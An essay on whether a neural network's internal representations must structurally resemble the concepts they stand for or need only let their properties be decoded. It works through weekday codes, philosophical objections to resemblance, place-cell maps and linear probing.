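# Must an Internal Representation Resemble Its Concept, or Only Let Its Properties Be Decoded?

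## What it means for a network to represent a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes on the new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, four thousand numbers specify a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, so researchers treat activation vectors as points and talk about the distances and angles between them. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but it doesn't label the resulting activation vectors with what they represent.

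Researchers say that networks represent things such as days of the week, the colour of an object, or the truth of a statement. They usually base such claims on one of two kinds of evidence. Sometimes the activation vectors for a concept's instances are arranged in the same pattern as the instances themselves, as when the vectors for the seven days form a ring in calendar order. In other cases, researchers build a decoder, a separate program that takes an activation vector as input, and show that it can recover some property of what the network is processing. The first kind of evidence suggests that a representation should have to resemble what it represents, while the second suggests that it is enough for a decoder to recover the relevant properties. A state can meet one standard and fail the other, even in examples simple enough to work out on paper.

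### Vehicle and content

A road map is ink on paper that represents roads. Philosophers call the ink the vehicle of the representation and the roads its content. In a network, the vehicle is an internal state, such as an activation vector or a direction in the space of such vectors, and the content is what that state represents.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, often use the word "feature" both for a property of the input and for the network's internal representation of it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, gives examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network, but they also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Elhage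 and colleagues (2022) mostly meant properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also described features as directions in activation space.

This mistake matters because a researcher can correctly identify a vehicle and still be wrong about its content. If one direction in an image classifier separates photographs of dogs from all the others in a test set, the researcher has found a vehicle, but can't tell whether its content is *dog* or *fluffy thing* without testing a fluffy thing that is not a dog. Vehicles also have properties that their contents lack. A ring of seven vectors representing the days of the week has a diameter and empty stretches between one day's vector and the next, but nothing in the week need correspond to either.

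### Literal and second-order likeness

A paint chip represents a colour by having that colour. This is literal likeness, in which the vehicle shares the property it represents. A neural network is not expected to represent things this way, since its activation vector for a red object is not red. A bar chart of city populations has a different kind of likeness. Longer bars stand for larger cities, so relations among the bars match relations among the cities. Philosophers and psychologists call this second-order likeness, or structural correspondence, which is a mapping from internal states to the things they represent that preserves a pattern of relations. From here on, "resemblance" means this kind of likeness. It is a property of a set of states, since a single vector has no pattern of relations to match.

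Before anyone can check a claim of this kind, it must specify the represented world, the representing world, the aspects of each that take part, and the correspondences between the two. The psychologist Stephen Palmer gave this list in 1978, and *A Central Problem in Representing Human Knowledge in Artificial Systems* (Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach, 1983) restates it. For the ring of days, the represented world is the week, and the aspect that takes part is the order of the days. The representing world is a set of activation vectors, and only their angles take part.

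Neuroscience shows why the choice of aspect matters. Poldrack (2020) recounts in *The physics of representation* that the part of the cortex that responds to touch keeps some of the body's layout. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire most when the animal is in one particular spot. They do not keep the layout of a room, since neighbouring place cells need not stand for neighbouring spots, but most neuroscientists still say they represent space. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that philosophers who want a structural correspondence here look for it in how the cells fire together rather than in where they lie. Likewise, a unit's place in a network's list of units means nothing, so any resemblance has to be in the activation values.

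Decodability is the degree to which a property can be recovered from internal states by a decoder of a stated kind. It does not require a matching pattern. The usual decoder is a probe, which researchers train on a network's activations while keeping the network fixed. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then applies a threshold, a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities) or nothing further. The kind of decoder matters. Poldrack cites a remark by the vision scientist David Marr that the way a system represents information affects how easy it is to do different things with it. For example, anyone can spot a multiple of ten in decimal by its final zero, but recognizing one in binary takes some arithmetic, even though the binary numeral determines the fact just as completely.

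### Seven days in three codes

Suppose one layer of a network has to carry the day of the week a sentence mentions. Here are three ways it might do so.

Code A uses two numbers per day and places the days on a circle of radius 1 in calendar order, 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees apart. Monday is (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), and so on. Code B uses the same seven points but assigns them in the order Monday, Thursday, Saturday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Friday, so no two consecutive days are neighbours on the circle. Code C uses seven numbers per day and gives each day its own coordinate. Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on.

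A linear readout identifies every day in all three codes. In codes A and B, the days are the corners of a regular heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six. In code C, looking at one coordinate is enough. A researcher who trained a linear probe to name the day would therefore get a perfect score on each code and could not tell the codes apart from the scores.

Decoding the weekend does distinguish the codes. On a circle, one straight line can split off a group of points only if the group forms an unbroken stretch. Saturday and Sunday form one in code A, but in code B Tuesday sits between them, so no line can split them off. Code C allows the split, with a weight of 1 on the coordinates for Saturday and Sunday, 0 on the rest, and a threshold of one half. Seven days can each be marked yes or no in 128 ways, and a linear readout can produce all 128 from code C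 but 44 from code A. Code B also supports 44, but 28 of these differ from code A's.

The function "tomorrow" turns each day's vector into the next day's. In code A it is a rotation by 51.4 degrees, which a single two-by-two matrix performs for all seven days, and applying the matrix three times gives "three days from now". No linear map computes "tomorrow" in code B. Thursday sits between Monday and Saturday on that code's heptagon, so Monday + Saturday equals about 1.25 × Thursday. Because a linear map preserves such equations, Tuesday + Sunday would have to equal the same multiple of Friday. But Tuesday + Sunday points to 180 degrees, while Friday lies at about 309. Adding a constant does not help, because the seven vectors sum to zero both before and after the move, which forces the constant to be zero. Code B still contains the information needed, and a network could compute "tomorrow"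 from it with a non-linear layer that first identified the day and then wrote out the next one.

In code C, "tomorrow" is a permutation matrix, a seven-by-seven table with a single 1 in each row and column. It maps every day to the next correctly, but the order of the week is in the reader's weights and not in the vectors, which are all the same distance from each other. A different permutation matrix could step through the days in alphabetical order just as easily.

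| | Code A: circle, calendar order | Code B: circle, scrambled order | Code C: one coordinate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per day | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Linear readout names each day | yes | yes | yes |
| One linear cut isolates the weekend | yes | no | yes |
| "Tomorrow" | a rotation | no linear map | a permutation matrix |
| Calendar order | in the distances | in neither the distances nor any linear reader | in the reader's weights |

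Palmer called representations like A intrinsic and those like C extrinsic. As Dirlich et al. summarize the distinction, a representation is intrinsic when the representing relation has the same built-in constraints as the relation it represents, and extrinsic when the representing relation's own structure is arbitrary. In code A, seven turns of 51.4 degrees lead back to the start, just as moving forward seven days leads back to the same weekday. The vectors of code C don't impose this constraint, so whoever sets the weights has to add it.

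It seems wrong to decide whether code C represents the order of the week by looking at its vectors alone. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that nobody can evaluate a claim for a particular representation without specifying the processes that operate on it. His subject was whether the mind stores images as pictures or as abstract propositions, and he showed that wide classes of different codes, each with suitable processes, predict the same behaviour. Code A with a rotation and code C with a permutation matrix are a small example, because both produce the same answer to every question about tomorrow. Anderson thought that only decisive physiological data could settle such a dispute about the mind. Researchers can inspect every activation in a network, so they are better placed than he was to find out which code is there, but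 they still have to examine the processes that read it.

### Three questions under one heading

The choice between resemblance and decodability looks like one dispute, but at least three questions go by that name.

One philosophical question is what makes a state a representation. An answer has to explain how a state can be about one thing in particular and how it can be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem from Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, why does the state mistakenly represent *dog* rather than correctly represent *dog or badly lit horse*? Correlation cannot answer this, since the state correlates with both. Structural correspondence has a similar weakness because one pattern can match many things, so most philosophers who favour it add a condition about how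 the system uses the correspondence. Harding (2023), in a proposal for research on language, requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information to perform a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same condition on information but objects to tying the definition to a particular task, arguing that the resulting claims lose generality.

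A ring of vectors or a high probe score could be good evidence that a state is a representation without being what makes it one, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself. Code C shows that the absence of a ring is only weak evidence against a network's handling of the calendar. The presence of a ring in calendar order is some evidence of representation, because it would be surprising if the order of days had played no part in training. The strength of that evidence is less clear, since statistical regularities in the training text can produce such a ring whether or not the network computes with it.

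For a researcher to call a state *interpretable*, a person must be able to read it. In code A, someone who has located Monday and Tuesday can work out where the other five days lie, whereas codes B and C require a labelled example of nearly every day. Resemblance is therefore a real advantage to the researcher, but the network may work equally well with code C. Decoding can also serve outsiders rather than the system being decoded. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, mention recordings of brain activity that an authentication system treats merely as a signature of the individual. The decoder works, but its success is little evidence of what the activity does for the brain.

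Landau and Keren mainly criticize an inference that treats these questions as one. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that larger and better models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar patterns, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren accept "representation" as a useful engineering word for a model's internal encodings, but deny that similar geometry settles what the encodings are about. They are surely right, because two networks that shared code B would have identical geometry.

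### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish four aspects of an internal state.

The state may *carry information*, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. All three day codes carry the same amount, about 2.8 bits, enough to single out one day in seven. The information may be *useful*, which depends on the system's goals. Wall texture is normally irrelevant to a rat looking for food in a maze, but it matters if the rat might climb out. The information may be in a *usable format*. Signals leaving the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes several more stages of processing. Conversely, a brain might hold wall texture in an easily readable form that serves no current goal. Finally, the state may *actually be used*, meaning that it has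 a causal effect on what the system does next. Information can be relevant and easy to read without affecting behaviour.

Different fields stop at different points on this list. Much machine-learning writing calls any function of the input a representation of it. That usage is often harmless, but under it a representation can never be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before. Baker and colleagues class both linear decoding and representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by their tables of pairwise similarities between stimuli, as tests of usable format. On this classification, resemblance and decodability are more alike than they look. Both concern what some reader could do with a state, and meeting either standard doesn't show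 that the system contains such a reader.

The paper also reports an informal poll of visitors to its poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, who were asked which notion of representation they used when thinking and which they relied on when publishing. Some thought in terms of use but relied on format when they published, and nobody did the reverse.

To show that a network uses a representation, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state to see how the output changes. For example, stimulating a motion-sensitive region of a monkey's cortex shifts its judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has something close to code A for the days of the week. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. When they moved the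 model's internal state steadily round the ring at an early layer, the later layers responded in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly in between. Clock times mentioned in the prompt shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and words like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. The model seems to have seven states in a circle, with little represented between them.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around such a ring. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 into February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the internal state from month questions into plain addition problems, the model produced the predicted sum (or that sum plus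 100) in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Weekdays and hours behaved similarly. The calculation may still get its starting day from the ring, but the model does not use the rotation that makes code A so convenient. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that GPT-2, an older model, has the circles yet shows only trivial accuracy on the same kind of question.

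Actual use is not an adequate definition of representation on its own. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound. The stored pattern does nothing for that person's understanding until they learn the language, when it begins to help a good deal. A definition that required present effects would not count the pattern as a representation until then. Use also does not settle what a representation is about. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but they still disagree about whether its activity represents frog food or small moving objects.

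## Resemblance as preserved relations

Anyone who says that internal states resemble what they represent is comparing two sets. Let V be a set of states and T a set of things, for example seven activation vectors and the seven days. Let R be a relation between states, such as "next to each other on the circle", and let S be a relation between things, such as "one day apart". A map f assigns a thing in T to each state in V. It is a structural correspondence if, for any two states v and w,

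R(v, w) holds exactly when S(f(v), f(w)) holds.

Code A, the circle in calendar order, meets this condition because two of its vectors are neighbours exactly when their days are one day apart. Code B puts the days on the same seven points in scrambled order, and no two neighbours are one day apart.

### Isomorphism, homomorphism and partial correspondence

If f pairs each state with exactly one thing and each thing with exactly one state, it is an isomorphism. Networks rarely provide one. A language model produces a slightly different vector for "Monday" in each sentence, so fifty sentences give fifty states for one day. A homomorphism is a relation-preserving map that lets several members of one set map to the same member of the other. It can accommodate the fifty states for Monday if R relates clusters of vectors rather than exact points.

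Several things can also share one state. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026), imagines a thermometer whose column moves only in whole centimetres from 0 to 100. It has 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, so no isomorphism exists. Maley therefore maps temperatures to heights, and 20.1 and 20.4 degrees can both map to 20 centimetres. Because these different temperatures have equally tall columns, it is no longer true that one temperature is higher exactly when its column is taller. A taller column still always means a higher temperature, which is usually all that mathematicians require of a homomorphism.

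In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory agrees with Maley that homomorphism is the better notion, since isomorphism would forbid any redundancy in a system of representation. But Mallory's own definition of homomorphism keeps the "if and only if". For ordered quantities such as temperature, that condition forces every temperature to have its own height in a thermometer, which implicitly restores the one-to-one requirement.

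A partial correspondence covers only some of the states, things or relations. *Neural Representations Unobserved*, a draft by Facchin that is still under review, adapts a version from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004). This version pairs some parts of the vehicle one to one with some parts of the target, and a single relation among the vehicle's parts must correspond to a single relation among the target's parts. A map that showed some distances by spacing and others by the darkness of its dots would fail this requirement. Partial correspondence also comes in degrees. If Monday and Tuesday swap places in code A, five of the seven neighbouring pairs are still one day apart.

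### Goodman's objections to likeness

The best-known attack on resemblance comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) against the idea that pictures represent things by looking like them. Resemblance is reflexive, since everything resembles itself, but hardly anything represents itself. Resemblance is also symmetric, so the Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, yet only the portrait represents the other. Resemblance is not sufficient for representation, since two cars from one assembly line are nearly identical and neither is a picture of the other. Nor is it necessary, because almost anything can stand for almost anything else. Goodman later added that any two things share some properties, so calling them similar conveys little without saying in what respect.

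The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman (1970) asked people to judge how similar the shapes of fifteen US states were, once from the names alone and once with the outlines in view. The two sets of judgements agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman proposed that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. The experiment measured judgements, from which they inferred the match between internal states and shapes. But the proposal answers two of Goodman's points, because it doesn't require literal likeness and it requires the theorist to name the respect in which the two sides are alike, namely R and S.

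Defining resemblance as preserved relations does not answer the logical objections. Every isomorphism has an inverse, and every set is isomorphic to itself, so this kind of resemblance is still symmetric and reflexive. A many-to-one homomorphism need not have a counterpart in the other direction, but every set is still homomorphic to itself. The objection that resemblance is not sufficient for representation also remains. According to Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, Robert Cummins (1996) accepted that isomorphism is enough for representation, and that a structure therefore represents everything it is isomorphic to. O'Brien and Opie instead made representation a relation among the vehicle, the thing represented, and a system whose behaviour towards that thing depends on the vehicle. This relation is asymmetric, since drivers use a map to get around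 Madison and not the reverse, but the asymmetry comes entirely from how the map is used.

Words such as "red" remain counterexamples to the claim that all representation works by preserved relations, but most defenders claim only that some of it does.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more damaging problem, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman argued that any large enough collection of things can bear any pattern of relations. So if we say only that *some* relation among the things has a certain structure, we say little more than how many things there are.

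We can label any seven distinct activation vectors with the days of the week in any order, even if a network produced them for seven unrelated sentences. If we then call two vectors "linked" when their labels are one day apart, the links match the cycle of the week exactly. Seven points can be joined into a ring in 360 ways, and whatever the labelling, one of those rings follows the calendar.

A reported resemblance is stronger evidence if the researcher fixed the relation in advance and would have accepted few others. Suppose R has to be neighbourhood on a given circle with seven positions. Seven days can go into seven positions in 5,040 ways. Neighbouring days stay neighbours only if the days run in order around the circle. Monday can take any of the seven positions and the rest can follow clockwise or anticlockwise, so 14 placements succeed, or 1 in 360. If the researcher would also accept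 "two places apart" or "three places apart" as the relation, 42 placements succeed, or 1 in 120. If the researcher is completely free to define the relation afterwards, every placement succeeds.

Maley gives the same construction for his thermometer. Suppose 0 degrees maps to 12 centimetres, 1 degree to 44, and 2 degrees to 5, and we invent an order on heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The map preserves structure in the technical sense, but nobody would call the device a thermometer. Maley therefore admits only relations that belong to magnitudes, such as greater and less. A ring has no greatest or least member, so it does not fit his one-dimensional definition directly, but the distances between its points do. In code A, the vectors for days that are one, two and three days apart are separated by about 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, so distance grows with the interval.

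This restriction rules out invented relations but doesn't settle the representation's content. The 14 successful placements also mean that a finished ring fits the week in 14 ways, and its distances don't determine which vector is Monday. The same ring fits the seven letter names of the musical notes, which also repeat in a cycle. Nirshberg and Shapiro make the point with a coarse map of Madison, which may fit another city, an amusement park or an office floor plan equally well. Facchin argues that structural representations are never ambiguous, because the mapping pairs their parts with parts of the target one to one. That is true once someone has chosen a mapping, but 14 one-to-one mappings fit the ring to the week.

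### Exploitation and the place-cell map

Most defenders of structural representation therefore add a condition on how the representation is used. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain how it functions as one, and that this can be done for map-like states. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) and Nicholas Shea (2018) developed this idea by requiring that the system exploit the correspondence, so that the correspondence helps explain the system's success at some task.

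Gładziejewski's account, as Facchin presents it, has four conditions. The vehicle must be structurally similar to the target, and this similarity must guide what the system does about the target. The guidance must be able to continue when the system is out of contact with the target, as when someone at home plans a walk. The system must also be able to detect errors that the vehicle causes.

Hippocampal place cells are the standard case. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes how cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly, so their activity is correlated. Here R is "strongly connected", which holds between cells, and S is "adjacent", which holds between places. (Maley says that nearby place cells represent nearby places, which conflicts with the anatomy that Poldrack reports.) In several models of route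 planning, the network runs "offline", without the animal moving, and uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

In a simplified version of how this could work, a rat can get from A to C through B, or by a longer path through D and E. Activity begins at the cell for C and spreads along strong connections. After one step it reaches the cells for B and E, and after two steps it reaches A's cell through B's, so the rat sets off towards B. The calculation gives the right answer because strong connections between cells match open paths between places. It also avoids the problem raised by Newman's construction, because activity spreads along physical connections and is unaffected by relations that an observer defines. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, which removes the ambiguity of a bare pattern. But that link between cell and place is a correlation, so even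 this favourite example of structural representation relies on something besides structure.

Rats may not use place cells in this way. Shea, replying to critics of his 2018 book, agrees with Elisabeth Camp that more detail is needed before anyone can conclude that place cells form a structural representation or a map. He defines a structural representation as one in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things they stand for. A later process may respond systematically to each state in an ordered range even if the relations between those states represent nothing. The planning models satisfy the definition because the planner uses the strength of a connection to determine whether two places adjoin. If the rat's brain only looked up a direction for each active cell, the cells would not meet the definition, however closely their co-activation matched the room's layout.

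If we swap Monday and Tuesday in code A, a reader that computes "tomorrow" by rotating one place round the circle gets four of the seven days right. Only this reader relies on the correspondence, so a reader that stores a separate answer for each vector can still get all seven right after the swap, given suitable entries.

### How a structural representation can be wrong

Error is hard to explain on a pure resemblance theory. Suppose someone puts a wall between A and B while the rat is away. The connection between the cells for A and B stays strong, so the network no longer matches the room. But it still matches the room as it was, along with many other possible layouts. If the network represents whatever it matches, it doesn't misrepresent anything.

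Cummins dealt with this by separating what a representation means from its target, the thing a system applies it to on a given occasion. The network may match the old layout perfectly, but the rat applies it to the new room, and the error is the mismatch between the old layout and the new room. Exploitation theories reach a similar result by appealing to past success. The connection between the cells for A and B helped the rat navigate because the places were adjacent, so it represents them as adjacent, which is wrong once the wall is in place. This misrepresentation then explains why the rat fails to reach C by way of B.

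Facchin describes two ways the match can deteriorate. One part of the vehicle may correspond to several parts of the target, as if a single dot on a map stood for both Paris and Rome. Or the vehicle may show a relation that does not hold, as when a map puts Rome north of Paris. In either case, someone who relies on the map becomes less likely to succeed other than by luck. On this account the content is causally relevant, because changing the structural similarity also changes the odds of success.

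### Are indicators different in kind?

An indicator is a state that reliably accompanies some condition, as a dashboard warning light accompanies a nearly empty tank. Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the idea, typically held that a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C, given R, is 1. A decoder for a yes-or-no property needs such a state, or something close to it. If structural representations are only elaborate indicators, resemblance and decodability differ less than their defenders suppose.

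Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that structural representations and indicators differ only in degree. They imagine a spring scale whose spring lengthens by a centimetre for each added gram and stays still in between. The scale is coarse, but a longer spring still means a heavier load. Next they make the spring respond only to every second gram, then every fourth, and so on, until it makes a single jump at 100 kilograms. The scale is now a switch that indicates whether a load weighs at least 100 kilograms. None of these changes removed the preserved order, so they count the switch as a structural representation with very low resolution.

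Maley accepts this for the scale, provided its capacity is below 200 kilograms, since otherwise it would jump again, but he denies that it holds for all indicators. A supermarket conveyor might stop when a sensor measures that a carton of milk is close enough, or when the carton breaks a beam of light. Engineers could give the distance sensor ten levels, but they could not refine the beam sensor in the same way, because a carton cannot be more or less present. The beam example is questionable, because a real light sensor responds to how much of the beam gets through, which is a magnitude. Whether a detector has a hidden scale may depend on which part of its mechanism one describes.

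Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a thermostat whose detector strip has a shape at 33 degrees that is more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34. With suitable wiring for each shape, the thermostat still controls the furnace correctly. They conclude that resemblance among an indicator's states plays no part in how the indicator functions. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that a resemblance may still exist for anyone who knows how to decode the states. Their example is a four-by-four sheet of brain cells in which the four active cells in the middle form a square. If the cells are rearranged in a single row, the active ones no longer look like a square, but a process that uses each cell's old coordinates can still recover the shape.

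The reply proves too much if the key can be a table with a separate entry for each state, because then any seven distinguishable states resemble the week, and Newman's objection applies again. The sheet of cells differs from the scrambled strip because the process that reads the sheet uses the coordinates to work out which cell is left of which. Nirshberg and Shapiro make this distinction themselves when they discuss the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervets have separate calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could order the calls by how high up the predators usually are, but the monkeys don't use that order, so Nirshberg and Shapiro agree with Shea that the set of calls is not a structural representation. (They still count each call as a very coarse one.) The same conclusion seems to apply to the scrambled thermostat.

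They are more convincing when they question the supposed advantages of structure. O'Brien holds that the curvature of an ordinary thermostat's metal strip can control the furnace because it mirrors the temperature. But if someone glues the strip so that it no longer bends with the temperature, any given curvature still has the same effect on the furnace. A nerve cell that makes a frog snap at flies likewise has its effect whether or not a fly set it off. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski respond that the correspondence explains *successful* control, which is true, but a correlation with flies explains successful snapping just as well. Both sides also end up appealing to how the system uses a state to settle what the state is about. Structure does help explain how one rule can serve many cases. A mechanism that responds to the amount of bending can handle a new temperature, whereas a lookup table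 has no entry for it.

Maley and Mallory disagree about whether this use is part of what makes a representation structural. Maley holds that "structural" and "analog" name the same type of representation, in which magnitudes represent magnitudes, and that the operations performed on a representation are a separate matter. He deliberately leaves open what makes something a representation at all. Mallory reserves "structural" for cases in which some computation acts on the relations. He notes that an analogue format can help even without such a computation, because a small disturbance causes only a small error. In code A, noise that pushes Monday's vector slightly too far along the circle turns it into Tuesday or Sunday, while in code B it becomes Thursday or Friday. If small errors do less harm than large ones, the correspondence helps explain success even though no computation acts on it.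 That would count as exploitation on the broad definition but not on Mallory's.

His stricter requirement helps in thinking about networks. A network given one weekday holds only one vector of the ring, just as a thermometer shows only one height at a time. A later layer can then use the ring's structure only by processing that vector according to its position, as a rotation does. When a prompt mentions two days, the network holds both vectors at once and can compare them. Mallory argues that attention heads, the components of a language model that relate different positions in a text, make relations between vectors available by computing their dot products, and that older recurrent networks have no comparable operation.

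### Does structure do the explaining?

Facchin accepts the standard account of structural representation for the sake of argument but denies that anyone has observed one in a brain. Many philosophers of neuroscience want to explain thought by describing physical mechanisms, and want the contents of representations to have effects. Structural representations could satisfy both aims, because the shape of the vehicle is physical and also determines how it represents its target. But parts of a mechanism should be observable. Facchin looks for suitable vehicles in the responses of single neurons, in the maps laid out across the cortex and in the space of activity patterns, and concludes that none meets the conditions. If so, neuroscientists must give up either representations or the demand for mechanisms.

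The argument depends heavily on the choice of definition. Facchin calls his version liberal, but it requires a one-to-one pairing, and he counts it as a failure when one part of the vehicle corresponds to several parts of the target. On Maley's definition, that is ordinary limited resolution, as in the thermometer with 101 heights. The same brain activity could therefore fail Facchin's test and pass Maley's. The dilemma also assumes that no other kind of representation is compatible with mechanistic explanation, which is hard to accept if indicators explain success as well as Nirshberg and Shapiro say.

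Artiga (2026) points out that structural representation is meant to answer critics who think cognitive science could manage without representations, by picking out processes that are hard to explain without them. Artiga doubts that any plausible definition achieves this. According to Maley, one of Artiga's worries is that the visual cortex might preserve the layout of the visual field merely because doing so saves energy as the brain develops, and later stages of processing might not use the layout. Such a match would be real, stable and easy to measure, but it would not be evidence of what the brain represents.

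Mauricio Suárez goes further in his account of scientific models. He holds that a model represents its target if scientists direct it at the target and competent users can draw conclusions about the target from it. Similarity can help but is not required. In *Neural representations*, Astobiza (2025) accepts that this account may suit equations and diagrams but argues that it does not extend to brains. A brain has no outside user to interpret its activity, so its later stages have to compute with whatever structure that activity already has, and this often makes structural correspondence necessary. Part of his evidence is a study by Vollan and colleagues (2025) of grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. As Astobiza describes it, navigation collapsed when the fixed relations among groups of these cells broke down, although the decision-making circuits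 were intact.

Even on that description, the result would not show that navigation depends on resemblance. Disrupting the relations among cells probably also destroys information about where the animal is, and an animal without that information would get lost under any theory. A better test would rearrange the states consistently, so that each place still had its own distinct pattern but nearby places no longer had similar ones. Codes A and B differ in this way. If navigation then failed while a decoder could still identify every place, the changed relations would be the likely cause. A system that had time to learn the new arrangement might recover, much as code C works with a suitable reader. Astobiza's case is therefore stronger as a claim about how brains compute quickly and generalize than as one about what any representation requires.

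Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, try to explain how a mechanism could use structural similarity. They require the mechanism to refer to a target, identify some of the target's characteristics, and evaluate the information it has, for instance by checking whether several sources agree. A typewriter does not qualify, because it responds to keystrokes in the same way whether or not the sentence is true. The rat at the new wall might qualify if it could compare the planned path with what it sees. This demanding condition is close to Gładziejewski's requirement of error detection. It seems better to separate it from the question of whether a state *can* be wrong, since a frog that snaps at a pellet has presumably made a mistake even if nothing in the frog can detect it.

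Mamak and Miłkowski formally define similarity using an infomorphism, a notion from the logic of information flow. An infomorphism relates two classifications, each consisting of items and the types they belong to. For the days of the week, the items in one classification could be activation vectors, with seven regions of the space as types, and the items in the other could be sentences, with the days they mention as types. One function maps each region to a day, and another maps each sentence to the vector it produces. The pair of functions is an infomorphism if a sentence's vector lies in a region exactly when the sentence mentions that region's day. Mamak and Miłkowski also allow a looser version in which the match holds to a degree, for at least some items and types.

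Set up this way, an infomorphism is just a perfect decoder. Codes A and B both satisfy the definition, because it doesn't constrain how the seven regions lie relative to one another. To capture resemblance as preserved relations, we have to use pairs as the items, classifying pairs of vectors by distance and pairs of sentences by the number of days between them. Code A satisfies this version, but codes B and C do not.

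## Decoding, and the argument from readable to represented

A perfect decoder can work with any arrangement of vectors, even a scrambled one, as long as each vector reliably indicates which property is present. Real decoders make mistakes, so researchers who claim that a layer carries a property have to report both the decoder's accuracy and the accuracy expected from guessing.

### Training and testing a probe

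Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model distinguishes weekends from weekdays. She collects several thousand sentences that each mention a day of the week, and labels a sentence 1 if the day is Saturday or Sunday and 0 otherwise. She runs the sentences through the model and saves the layer's activation vector for the word that names the day. She then trains a probe on four fifths of the vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest.

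For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It answers "weekend" if s is above zero. For code A, the circle in calendar order, the weights (0.22, −0.97) and the constant −0.56 give a score of about 0.34 for Saturday and Sunday, and about −0.34 or lower for the other five days.

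To choose among several answers, such as the seven day names, the probe needs a row of weights for each answer. It then applies a softmax to the resulting scores:

p = softmax(Wh + b).

Alain and Bengio (2016) used this form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label less probability. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A poor score is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky training run, though it could with a multi-layer probe.

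The right baseline depends on the labels. If all seven days are equally common, a probe that always answers "weekday" is right 71 per cent of the time, so a score of 75 per cent would be unimpressive. If the probe has to name the day, a random guess is right 14 per cent of the time. Testing on held-out vectors matters because a layer may have more dimensions than the researcher has sentences, and then a linear probe can usually fit the training labels even if they are random. Some early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce millions of numbers per image. Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random thousand of them, partly to avoid this problem.

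A decoder also ignores everything in the vectors except the chosen property. The weekend might account for a tiny fraction of the variation among a layer's vectors and still be perfectly decodable. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend training a model in the other direction, from properties to activations, to find out which of several sets of properties best accounts for a layer's activity.

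### From brain scans to network layers

Neuroscientists were decoding brain activity in this way well before anyone trained probes on artificial networks. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe a typical experiment. A person looks at striped patterns of two orientations while a scanner measures the response in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. With N voxels, each viewing gives a point in N-dimensional space. The researchers train a linear classifier on some of the data to separate the points for the two orientations, then test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the activity distinguishes the orientations.

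Earlier methods averaged activity over a whole region and so lost any information in its pattern. Haxby and colleagues (2001) used patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex to decode whether people were looking at faces, even after leaving out the area many researchers regarded as the brain's specialised face module. Kamitani and Tong (2005) decoded the orientation of stripes from activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input.

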